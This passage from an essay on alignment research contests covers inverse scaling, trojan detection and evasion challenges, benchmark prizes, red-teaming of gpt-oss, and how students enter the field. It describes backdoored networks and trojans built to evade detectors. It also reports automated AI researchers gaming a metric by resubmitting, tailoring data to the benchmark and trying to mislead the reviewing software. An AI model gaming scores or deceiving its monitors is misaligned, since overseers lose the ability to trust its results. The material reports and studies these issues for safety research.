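The organisers withheld all the second prizes and the grand prize. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many tasks showed inverse scaling but did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. For example, it would be hard to justify awarding $100,000 for a model's trouble with an altered proverb. Entrants therefore found it easier to show inverse scaling than to show real-world importance, which the organisers cared about most, and under the rubric inverse scaling alone did not earn a large prize.

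The 11 prizes totalled $55,000, or 22% of the advertised pool. That is about $556 for each of the 99 submissions, almost exactly the average for the AI Alignment Awards. Entrants who divided the whole pool by the number of submissions would have expected about $2,500. The organisers had made clear that awards depended on quality, so they broke no promise, but the advertised total is a poor guide to what a contest will pay. Open Philanthropy recommended a $49,500 grant for the contest to FAR AI, the nonprofit that handled the prize money.

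The $55,000 would have paid a researcher earning $137,000 a year for about five months. For that money, the contest produced eleven sets of questions, which the organisers made public, and a paper that sorts them by likely cause. That seems a good price, but the $55,000 leaves out a lot of donated work. Seventeen volunteers reviewed submissions, staff at DeepMind ran the tests on their own models, OpenAI gave credits, and a data company supplied the workers who checked answers. The score was easy to calculate, but people with experience in machine learning still had to decide whether a falling score was important.

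Six of the eleven winning tasks came from people who listed university addresses, including students or staff at Stanford, Toronto, MIT and the National University of Singapore. All the winners became co-authors of the organisers' peer-reviewed paper. For a doctoral student sharing $5,000 with a partner, the publication may have mattered more than the money. Co-authorship was also easy for the organisers to give, and entrants could predict its value better than the value of a prize from an unfamiliar funder.

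### Reversals in larger models

McKenzie and colleagues suspected that some of the declines would reverse in larger models. Asked what a beagle is not, for example, a small model answers at random and is right about half the time. A larger one associates beagles with dogs but ignores the word "not", so it confidently picks the wrong answer. An even larger model might account for the "not" and answer correctly. As model size increased, accuracy would fall and then rise, forming a U-shaped curve.

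Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found this pattern on six of the eleven winning tasks. They used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. McKenzie and colleagues counted seven tasks, and added that on three of them the largest PaLM models had recovered only partly and still did worse than the smallest. When Wei and colleagues put a single worked example in the prompt, every downward trend became flat or U-shaped.

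OpenAI's GPT-4, also released after the contest, did well on Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra and scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect, but did badly on Memo Trap. On Prompt Injection, by contrast, models improved at first and then got worse as they grew, so tests on small models alone would have given false reassurance.

The organisers wanted to learn about future models, but a contest rule can only require a trend to hold in existing ones. Several winning tasks turned out to be poor predictors of how later models would behave. They were still useful as evidence that a trend across current models may reverse in later ones, which is less alarming than the finding the organisers were looking for and probably more reliable.

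Perez later returned to the subject with a new group in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether longer reasoning could make answers worse in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize hardly showed the effect, so the group wrote new ones. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions in the prompt.

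Researchers in 2026 have looked for inverse scaling in ordinary tests instead of specially written ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which small models average 66% and large ones 42%. Selection explains part of that gap, because those are the problems on which large models did worse.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, give a better idea of how common the pattern is. They tested 19 models from four families on questions about images, comparing larger and smaller models within each family on every type of question. The smaller model did better by their standard in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In one of the clearest cases, a jigsaw task, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters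 at a time, which favors the smaller model in this comparison, but a conventional model with 32 billion parameters also scored 22 points lower than the smaller model.

Only 133 of the 375 cases would pass the usual test of statistical significance without a correction for multiple comparisons, and some of those would pass by chance. In most of the affected families and question types, results went up and down as size increased instead of falling steadily. Inverse scaling is therefore real but uncommon, and it bears little resemblance to the steady decline that the grand prize required.

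### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Unlike the Inverse Scaling Prize, which asked people to find a problem, most of the Trojan Detection Challenge asked them to solve one. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) ran the challenge at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, with prize money from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of a picture, and then gives the output the attacker chose. A network with a trojan is a manageable stand-in for an AI system that behaves well under testing and badly elsewhere. Contest organisers plant the trojans themselves, so they know which networks have one and can mark entries exactly.

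The organizers trained thousands of small image-recognition networks for the contest. In the main track, entrants received a labelled set of normal and trojaned networks, built a detector and ran it on unlabelled ones. The score was the chance that the detector would rate a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

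In other tracks, entrants had to predict the output a trojan would cause, find the trigger's location and shape, or build trojans that existing detectors would miss. In a final round, entrants tried to detect trojans made with one of the best methods from the trojan-building track. Across the contest, 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions.

| Track | Measure | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
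| Detect trojans | Detection score | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Predict the trojan's output | Correct predictions | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true location | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Build trojans that evade detection | Detection score of the best detector (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | Detection score | 60.3% | 100% |

In a contest lasting a few months, entrants beat strong published detectors by more than 25 points in the main track and by almost 40 in the final round. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan that fools existing detectors may be easy to catch with a new one. The team that won the main track was named after Exness, a trading company where at least one team member had an email address. When a contest has a clear score, people from outside the field can contribute without first learning the arguments about alignment.

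The evasion track's metric was flawed. Entrants had to lower the score of the best detector, and the organisers had not foreseen what would happen below 50%. A detector that scores 30% is wrong more often than chance, so reversing its verdicts produces a score of 70%. To improve their ranking, entrants had a reason to push two of the detectors below 50%, even though this made their trojans easier to find by reversing the verdicts. The winning entries still beat the organisers' own trojans after Mazeika and colleagues allowed for this, so the error did limited damage. A score based on distance from 50% would have avoided it.

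The near-perfect detection scores may also overstate how well the detectors would work outside the contest. Entrants trained them on labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks, and someone who downloads a suspicious model has no matching set of labelled examples. Many winners used a different approach for each type of network, and the Exness team did well with simple statistics on the networks' internal numbers. Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well on every type.

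Even with an exact score, the organisers had to check entries by hand. They had banned entrants from training extra trojaned networks, because this would favour teams with more computing power. Software could not enforce the ban, so they relied on entrants' honesty and inspected the winners' code.

A second edition in 2023 moved to language models. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), entrants in one track had to find the triggers for thousands of trojans in a single model, while those in the other had to get a model to do things it had been trained to avoid. Each track had a version with a smaller model so that teams with less equipment could take part. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the entry page for one of these competitions, lists a $30,000 reward and a limit of five submissions a day during the development phase. The public rankings in that phase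 did not decide the winners.

A daily limit on submissions matters because any score contains some luck, so a team that could submit the same entry a thousand times would eventually get a flattering result. It could also use the scores to work out the answers. Even with a limit, the track on unwanted behaviour still needed human judgement, because the software that decided whether a model had misbehaved could be wrong. After the deadline, Mazeika (2023) announced in *TDC 2023 Update* that the organisers were evaluating that track manually and would contact the likely winners only afterwards.

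### SafeBench and the market for benchmarks

A metric-judged contest needs a good metric, and many alignment problems don't have one. The Center for AI Safety's next large contest paid people to create them. *$250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* invited benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Schmidt Sciences funded the contest, which ran from March 2024 to February 2025, long enough for a research team to start and finish a benchmark.

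The categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The centre's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, who shared the full $250,000. The organisers had promised three prizes of $50,000. If they awarded these, the other five winners received an average of $20,000 each.

A panel chose SafeBench's winners because no benchmark can measure how good benchmarks are. It therefore bore the costs of expert judging, but an organiser who pays for a good benchmark once can use it to judge many later contests cheaply. SafeBench rewarded eight entries, against 11 for the Inverse Scaling Prize, but paid out far more, an average of about $2,500 per submission compared with $556.

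One of the first prizes went to AgentDojo, a test of whether AI agents can do their work while someone is trying to mislead them. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, the company built it with ETH Zurich, and it appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, before the deadline. The prospect of $50,000 may have encouraged the team, but they would probably have built a benchmark good enough for a leading conference anyway. For work like this, SafeBench acted mainly as a recognition prize. Recognition can still be useful, because a benchmark only helps if developers run it, and an award may persuade them to try it.

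### Finding flaws in a released model

In 2025 OpenAI ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the blogger ndurner, who took part, reports over 600 submissions "despite slim odds of winning". Jurors from leading AI companies worked unpaid. Fifteen teams from among the winners and honourable mentions later presented their results to each other.

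A flaw is partly measurable, because another person can run the same test and see whether the model fails again. ndurner praised one report for including code with clear steps and for a finding that also held in o4-mini, another OpenAI model. This resembles the generality test in the Inverse Scaling Prize. But jurors still have to decide which repeatable flaws are serious, which would take 15 working weeks at an hour for each submission.

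The trading firm Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel set a narrower task, offering $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger in a model. An organiser who planted the trigger can check a claim almost immediately, so judging takes very little work however many people enter. But the contest measures how well people can find a deliberately planted flaw, which may differ from the flaws that ordinary training produces.

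### Publication as a condition of payment

Scored contests can grow very large. The ARC Prize, which concerns AI reasoning rather than alignment, attracted 1,455 teams in 2025, about 20 times the number that submitted entries to the Trojan Detection Challenge.

The ARC Prize also shows a conflict that alignment organisers may face. It pays winners only if they publish their method, and some teams prefer secrecy. A company may decide that a method that could bring in customers or investors is worth more than the prize. The public then learns that a high score is possible but not how to reach it, and the money goes to a team with a lower score.

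The argument for requiring publication is strong in alignment, because a sponsor who wants all developers to use a safety technique gains little from one that stays inside a single company. The Trojan Detection Challenge required winning teams to share their code, and about seven of the entrants co-wrote the final report with the organisers. Requiring publication is probably worthwhile even if it keeps a few secretive teams from entering.

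Publishing a contest entry carries a risk when the entry is a way to defeat safety measures. Mazeika and colleagues considered this before they paid people to build trojans that evade detection. They restricted that track to small networks that classify handwritten digits, which limited the harm anyone could do with the results. They also argued that if undetectable trojans are possible, defenders are better off knowing.

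### When AI systems can produce the entries

Contest organisers have usually been able to assume that a serious entry takes its author hours or days, but that assumption is weakening. The Alignment Research Center already lets entrants in its White-Box Estimation Challenge use a language model to write their code, and in August 2026 an Anthropic study tested how far AI systems could do such work with little human help.

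In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten ways language models misbehave, including agreeing with a user's false belief, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and stating something the model knows to be false. For each, they collected three to five public benchmarks and chose a small model to improve. Five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the problem for up to 48 hours.

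Each AI researcher read a survey of the literature, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. All five posted their results and code to a shared forum, so each could build on the others' work.

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking the appropriate root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an AI researcher could not win by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability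 to follow instructions, and kept one benchmark hidden to check the results.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. Participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea, at $150 an hour, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven problems. Chen's team then turned each idea into code and tested it in the same way.

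The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The leading AI methods also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a set of behavioural tests to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

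The human participants and the AI researchers competed on unequal terms, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison. People submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the AI researchers saw a score after every attempt and could try again. The AI researchers needed more than six hours on average to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that their early attempts usually fell short of it. They had little to beat on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

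The AI result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, while people supplied about four ideas for each problem. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one. Part of the lead is therefore luck, though success on the hidden benchmark shows that luck can't explain all of the improvement over the untrained models. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

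Even so, costs matter to anyone planning a contest. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the rental of a powerful processor for training. One human idea could cost $1,200. In the raffle example with a $20,000 prize and ten entrants, each person put in 36 hours of work, worth $1,800. For $1,800, an AI researcher could run for 450 hours, excluding training costs.

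A large increase in entries helps a sponsor who can score them automatically but would overwhelm a panel of judges. If the ELK contest had received ten times as many proposals, one judge spending an hour on each would have needed almost a year to read them. An organiser who relies on judges might have to charge a fee, limit entries per person or use software for the first selection, and each of these would discourage some of the outsiders whom open contests try to reach.

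More attempts also create more chances to game the metric. Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an AI system had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In ten it had written training data to resemble the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the software that reviewed its plans. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 came near the top of its leaderboard, and it was a resubmission of a method that already worked. However, these systems were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a contest would offer their owners money for a high score.

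The AI researchers also tended to propose similar methods. On the problem of agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach from the published literature. On power-seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. More than half of the listed ELK entrants had also chosen the same strategy, but hundreds of entries from a few AI models could repeat each other even more, so paying for additional entries may bring only slight improvements on the early ones.

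Sharing seemed to help the AI researchers. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one test, the AI researchers closed 17% of the gap, down from 23%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. If sharing does help, a prize would lose some of that benefit, because it would give the owners of AI researchers a reason to hide what worked. A funder could instead pay for one group of AI researchers directly and publish everything they find.

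All of this applies to problems that already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, an AI researcher has nothing to improve against, which makes contests such as SafeBench more valuable than they were in 2024. They give ELK as an example of a problem where success is hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that on such tasks, AI systems could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A panel judging theoretical proposals would then have more entries to read and could be less confident that the ones it approved were sound.

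Who or what wrote an entry matters a great deal to a sponsor who wants to find or teach people, but little to one who only wants a solution and can test it. Chen and colleagues let their human participants use AI assistants to look for papers and write up an idea, but required them to come up with the idea themselves. An essay contest could adopt the same rule, though judges would have trouble enforcing it from 500 words of finished text. They could learn more by interviewing the likely winners, which is practical for ten finalists but not for a thousand entrants.

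## How students have been drawn into alignment research

Sponsors who mainly want to find new researchers, as the AI Alignment Awards did, often start with students. Student groups and nonprofits have run many small contests and weekend events for this purpose. The prizes are often a few hundred dollars, less than a professional would charge for the work.

### Why students respond to small prizes

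Students' time costs less, so the same prize can draw more hours of work from them. In the Tullock model's example of ten entrants competing for $20,000, each entrant would work 36 hours if they could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, but 120 hours if they were students who could earn $15.

Students' lower potential earnings also make up for some of their inexperience. Suppose a student who could earn $15 an hour competes against a professional who could earn $50 and works five times as fast. The student gives up $75 in earnings to match an hour of the professional's work, only 50% more than the professional gives up. Under the model, the student has a 40% chance of winning.

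Most students have no established research topic, so they give up little by moving into alignment. Winning a prize can also help them start a research career. If a $500 award raises a student's chance of a $60,000 research job by five percentage points, it is worth $3,500 to the student, and the sponsor pays a seventh of that. A tenured professor gets much less career benefit from the same award.

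Alexander Turner won money in the last two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize and described his work in a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's final announcement. During the third round, while taking courses and doing research on molecule design, he spent 5 to 10 hours a week, on and off for a few months, on his "secret research" into limiting an AI system's side effects. He also thought about it on walks, in the shower and in boring classes. Over three months that would be about 65 to 130 hours, so his $2,500 prize comes to between $19 and $38 an hour.

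Turner had other reasons to do the work. He developed the idea for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and extended it as the final project for a statistics course. He wrote a second piece because Abram Demski had pointed out a serious flaw in the first, a comment that cost the prize's funder nothing. On a flight, Turner spent about five hours finding a solution, three making it more formal and five on presentation.

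### The case for gradual rewards

Turner's account and others like it persuaded Slepnev that money would do more good bringing people into the field than rewarding the best work, so he came to favour gradual rewards for beginners. If 50 beginners with equal chances compete for a $5,000 prize, they win an average of $100 each, but 49 of them get nothing. For the same money, the sponsor could pay each of them $100 for finishing a smaller piece of work. But a flat payment gives nobody a reason to do more than the minimum.

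One reader proposed a prize of a few thousand dollars that each person could win only once. Past winners could then earn smaller sums by mentoring new winners. This would have left more of the AI Alignment Prize for newcomers, but entrants could name a friend as their mentor, so someone would have to check that the mentoring had happened. Another reader suggested small prizes for good attempts that failed.

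A third reader thought that AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams, had been "significantly more effective" than the prize, but gave no figures. Such programmes need mentors, who were already scarce. Readers suggested that mentors take on teams instead of individuals, that beginners help one another, and that people from other fields teach general research skills. One researcher, apparently Kosoy, offered about four hours a week but did not know how to reach people who wanted a mentor. That would be about 200 hours a year, enough to spend an hour on every proposal in the ELK contest.

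### The Berkeley distillation contest

In 2022 EA Berkeley, an effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest for students to explain existing alignment research. John Wentworth, later a judge for the AI Alignment Awards, had inspired the contest with a post calling for more people to do such "distillation". The task suits beginners because they only need to understand what a researcher has already worked out.

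Five people who worked in alignment judged the entries, with two judges per entry. They scored depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They could add any number of points for merits not covered by the other criteria, and they also gave each entry a mark out of ten for overall impression.

The organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a score of 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. This corrects for harsh judges, but it penalises students whose judge received a strong batch. Of 48 entries, 19 were above average for both judges. If the judges' opinions had been unrelated, the number would have been about 12, so the judges agreed somewhat more than they would have by chance. The organiser then ranked the 19 by each judge's score, added the two ranks and gave prizes to the entries with the lowest totals.

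Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won first prize for explaining Wentworth's own research programme on the kinds of agents that evolution and training tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of how one small change can make an image classifier mislabel many different pictures. Six others won $500 each and nine won $250. Altogether 35% of entries won money, compared with 10% in the AI Alignment Awards. Rewarding a larger share of entries is closer to the gradual rewards Slepnev had in mind.

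Finding entrants took a lot of work. Students from 26 universities entered, and 165 people filled in an interest form, but many of them never submitted anything. At Berkeley, 30 people expressed interest and five entered, about two of whom had seen a flyer. Staffing a table on campus attracted nobody, probably because final exams were close. The organiser advised others to collect contact details early, send reminders up to the deadline, and allow more time for judging than seems necessary.

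The organiser spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest and other people spent about 70, or roughly three hours per entry. Most of the five Berkeley entrants were new to the group. A couple of the newcomers later joined its reading groups or came to its social events, and one planned to attend an effective altruism conference. A smaller contest at Berkeley had attracted seven entries, two of them from talented computer science students who had never encountered AI safety.

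The contest also helped other programmes find promising students. People running events asked for the winners' details, and Wentworth thought the winning entrant was at about the right level for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The organiser wrote up the contest too soon to know whether anyone had changed careers because of it.

### Weekend hackathons

A hackathon is a contest that lasts a few days. Apart Research, a nonprofit that uses hackathons to find AI safety researchers, had run 45 of them by November 2025, which drew more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 research reports. Apart Research has since reported totals of over 6,000 participants and 55 events.

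Apart Research settled on weekend events after trying other lengths. Its organisers found that people given three weeks spend less time on a project than people given two days. Longer events also discourage people with jobs, who expect rivals to keep working through the week. One-day events were too short for original research, and some winning teams at weekend events still had no working code, or even a firm idea, on Sunday morning.

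The organisers also try to remove the preparation that keeps people out of ordinary contests. They provide code that participants can run and adapt straight away, a report template and the judging criteria. Participants share ideas before the weekend and form teams around those ideas, which has worked better than matching people by background.

Hackathon prizes are small. In December 2022 Apart Research held a hackathon on testing AI systems, online and at five sites. Of the 63 people who signed up, 34 submitted 11 projects and shared $2,200 in prizes, an average of $65 each, or about $3 an hour for a 20-hour weekend. Later prizes have also been small. Apart's largest event so far, in November 2025, offered over $20,000 to more than 1,000 participants, or about $20 each, and its *AIxBio Hackathon* in April 2026 offered $4,000.

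Several of the December projects took up problems from that year's larger contests. One team applied a method for finding a model's latent knowledge to morally ambiguous cases. Others looked for inverse scaling in GPT-3 or planted trojans in language models. Another team received an honourable mention for a test of how well models resist learning from bad data, though a commenter noticed that a model that can't learn anything would get a perfect score. The flaw could have led judges to give the money to the wrong team in a $100,000 contest, but at a hackathon the team had spent only a weekend on the project and got useful criticism.

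A recent Apart Research hackathon had 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. *Running the Bogota hub* reports that the Bogota site had 179 applicants, of whom 33 turned up on the first day. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. Although Colombia held a national election on the last day, 25 people submitted, and 12 of them stayed until five in the morning to finish.

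Most participants at the site had never done AI safety research, yet it produced four of the 13 projects that received awards or honourable mentions, out of 216 submitted worldwide. It was probably the only site with expert mentors available all weekend, which may have helped, but four projects are too few to be sure. Participants wanted to continue, but nobody was free to support them. The organiser, a political scientist with a full-time job, thought the main limit on the group's further work was organisers' time, not money or talent.

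Apart Research invites the most promising teams to spend four to six weeks developing a proposal in its Studio programme, and then four to six months turning it into a paper as fellows. By November 2025, its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed papers. It also counted 30 placements at AI safety and other organisations, fewer than one for every 160 hackathon participants. Apart Research says it intends to support only a few people beyond the first stage. The true number of career changes may be higher, since it kept little data on people who took part at local sites.

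These figures include people who are not students. Apart Research also recruits experienced scientists and engineers, who can try alignment research for a weekend without leaving their jobs.

### Paying students to enter

Contest organisers usually learn only about the students who chose to enter. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2019), in *Increasing STEM undergraduate participation in innovative activities*, studied what happens when a sponsor also pays reluctant students to enter. They ran a three-month contest at the University of California, San Diego, to build an app that helps people fall asleep, with prizes of $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top three entries.

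After two months of advertising, 103 of the computer science department's 3,445 undergraduates had signed up. Graff Zivin and Lyons then picked 1,000 others at random and offered each of them $100 to join. Only 87 accepted, though they just had to put their name on the list and agree to receive emails. The original 103 also received $100, but they learned about it after signing up.

| | Volunteers | Students paid to join |
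|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 103 | 87 |
| Studying the most relevant subjects | 79% | 49% |
| Grades above the median | 66% | 52% |
| Submitted a project | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| Judges' average ranking of projects (7 is best) | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The paid students submitted almost as often as the volunteers, even though they could have taken the $100 and done nothing. Their projects ranked somewhat lower, but the difference could be chance. Among students with high grades, the two groups did about equally well. Among those with low grades, the paid students did much worse than the volunteers, who did best of all, perhaps because they knew they had abilities that exams hadn't measured.

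An organiser could therefore open a contest to everyone and save special invitations for students with good records. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the contest produced only about 17 projects, or roughly four for each combination of grades and payment. Graff Zivin and Lyons also did not randomise which students volunteered and which needed payment, so the two groups may differ in ways the study did not measure.

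Half of each group, chosen at random, received four emails during the contest intended to build their confidence. The emails had no clear effect overall. Of the students who received them, 7.4% submitted a project, compared with 10.4% of the others. Encouragement seemed to help students with low grades and hinder those with high grades. Encouraged students were more likely to say afterwards that they had run out of time, so the emails may have reminded busy students how much work remained.

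The payments were an expensive way to get more projects. The 87 reluctant students received $8,700 and submitted about seven projects, or roughly $1,240 per project. Including the $10,300 paid to volunteers, who would have taken part anyway, each additional project cost about $2,700. The ELK contest paid about half that per proposal, though it required much more specialised knowledge.

The low submission rate was not unusual for a contest lasting months, according to Graff Zivin and Lyons. Events with closer supervision or shorter deadlines have kept more participants. EleutherAI, for example, received over 500 applications for a summer research event and accepted 142 people, who joined projects that researchers had proposed.

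| Event | Starting group | Finished or submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego contest, volunteers | 103 signed up | About 10 | 10% |
| Berkeley distillation contest | 165 expressed interest | 48 entries | 29% |
| Apart Research, December 2022 | 63 signed up | 34 people | 54% |
| EleutherAI summer event | 142 accepted | 99 still active | 70% |
| Bogotá hackathon | 33 attended | 25 people | 76% |

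The starting groups are not equivalent. The Bogotá hackathon's rate falls to 14% when measured against its 179 applicants, and EleutherAI had already turned away most of its applicants. Still, organisers who want beginners to finish something would probably gain more from a short deadline and a team than from a larger first prize.

The number of prizes can also affect what people produce. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports another field experiment with a large life sciences company. One group competed for a single prize, and the other for the same total divided among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel work without reducing output on average, and it increased output among teams.

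This seems to contradict the theoretical case for offering several prizes when entrants differ in ability, but that case is about total effort, and a sponsor looking for an original idea may care more about the few best entries. *The Creativity Contest*, an experiment on getting creative ideas from employees, suggests a similar trade-off. A large prize judged by experts may be best for getting high-quality ideas, while many small prizes judged by colleagues would probably attract more ideas. The second design looks more suitable for a contest meant to teach students.

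### What mentored programmes cost and produce

Mentored programmes cost much more per person than hackathons. The figures below are Apart Research's own averages from November 2025, except those for the Bogotá hackathon. Apart Research also arranges free computing worth more than $1,000 for each Studio participant and more than $5,000 for each fellow.

| Programme | Length | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
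| Online hackathon with 300 participants | A weekend | About $42 |
| Bogotá hackathon | A weekend | $104 |
| Studio | 4–6 weeks | About $1,000 |
| Fellowship | 4–6 months | About $5,000 |

The Bogotá figure covers food, a venue and travel, but not the organiser's unpaid work or the prizes and judging, which Apart Research handled centrally.

At these average prices, 45 hackathons, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships would cost about $1.13 million. Divided among the 30 placements, that gives a rough estimate of $38,000 per new researcher. The $274,000 that the ELK contest paid out would cover about seven placements at that rate.

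The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since Apart Research's costs have changed over time. In a funding appeal earlier in 2025, Apart Research asked for $954,800 to run its programmes for a year, including $691,200 for eight staff. It had counted 26 placements in its first two and a half years, or about ten a year. If it spent the full budget and continued at that pace, each placement would cost more than $90,000. But it was planning to expand, so placements might have risen too.

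In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or the related field of AI control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only one person was working on making AI systems more capable.

The 72 alumni who replied were 46% of about 157, and 56 of them (78%) worked in alignment. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It may be below 78%, because people whose careers have gone well are probably more likely to answer.

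In 2024 MATS also extended its programme by four months for 36 participants, and it reports that 75% of them published their results as a paper, a forum post or code. The prize contests rarely followed their entrants for long enough to produce comparable numbers. A prize can be cheaper per entry, but a funder can't tell from the number of entries how many people will still be working on alignment two years later.

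### Who would have entered the field anyway

A mentored programme can have an excellent record without changing anyone's career, if its participants would have gone into alignment anyway. Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 78 end up working in alignment, but 60 would have done so regardless. It has added 18 researchers. If each place cost $5,000, the cost per additional researcher would be about $28,000, more than four times the cost per participant who ended up in the field.

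*Do AI safety talent programmes work* objects that the MATS alumni survey had no comparison group and combined answers of "possibly" and "probably" when estimating whether the programme had made a difference. About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The paper argues that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment anyway, so the survey may mostly reflect how well MATS chooses its participants.

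That argument is strong, but the 30% figure does not prove it. People who would have worked unpaid may still have needed a mentor, colleagues and a recognised programme on their CVs, so the programme may have helped them even if their stipends were wasted. The figure is also evidence that many of the other 70% could not have afforded to take part without the money, or would have chosen something else.

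Prizes have the same problem. Turner was already working on alignment when he won, and the Berkeley contest attracted students who had enough spare time and interest to read a research paper before their final exams. Testimonials don't solve it either. Luke Marks, a former fellow at Apart Research, credits the fellowship with a year and a half to two years of career progress, and he may be right, but he can only guess what he would have done without it.

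Popular programmes could measure their effect by filling their last few places at random from equally good applicants, then surveying everyone in the draw after two years. If 78% of participants and 60% of those who lost the draw went into alignment, a study with 100 people in each group would detect the difference about four times in five. Few programmes have enough places for this in one year, but they could combine several years or run the lottery together. A hackathon could do it sooner, since Bogotá alone had more than five applicants per attendee.

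### Contests as a way to hire

A hiring contest is meant to select capable people. Such selection makes training programmes hard to evaluate, but an employer does not have to show that the contest made anyone capable. Dwarkesh Patel ran his $20,000 essay contest to find such people to hire. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he expected a job advertisement to bring in 1,000 CVs from which he could learn little about who could work through a technical argument on an unfamiliar subject.

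Entrants chose one of four questions, such as how AI companies will make money or what countries outside the AI supply chain should do, and answered it in at most 1,000 words. The top three would win $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000. Patel told people not to worry if they lacked expertise. They could use language models for research, but he had picked questions where he found the models' answers unsatisfying. Winning did not guarantee a job offer, and people who didn't want the job could still enter.

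*Blog prize winners* reports that the prize received over 600 essays. With that many entrants, the Tullock model predicts that each would do only about $33 worth of work for the prize money, or 40 minutes at $50 an hour. A good essay takes far longer, so most serious entrants must have wanted something else, such as the job or an audience.

First prize went to Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, second to Ege Erdil, a co-founder of an AI start-up, and third to Michael Li, a master's student at Harvard. Two of the three already had demanding jobs, so the best essayists were not necessarily the most likely to accept an offer. Patel could still look for a collaborator among the runners-up, and the contest gave him a sample of every applicant's reasoning. But a reader accused one winner of submitting text written by a language model. Although this is hard to prove,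 an employer would want to interview finalists before relying on their essays.

The contest cost Patel only $33 an essay, and he could read all the essays in a working week at four minutes each. The entrants bore most of the cost. If the average essay took ten hours, they spent about 6,000 hours in total, worth $300,000 at $50 an hour.

A hackathon can test people on work closer to the job and give those who don't win a project to show others. Apart Research ran one over a weekend in March 2024 with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and participants created tasks for METR's tests. One participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined METR's technical staff largely because of the event. METR also got tasks it could use, so it would have benefited even without hiring anyone.

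## What moves established academics to change topic

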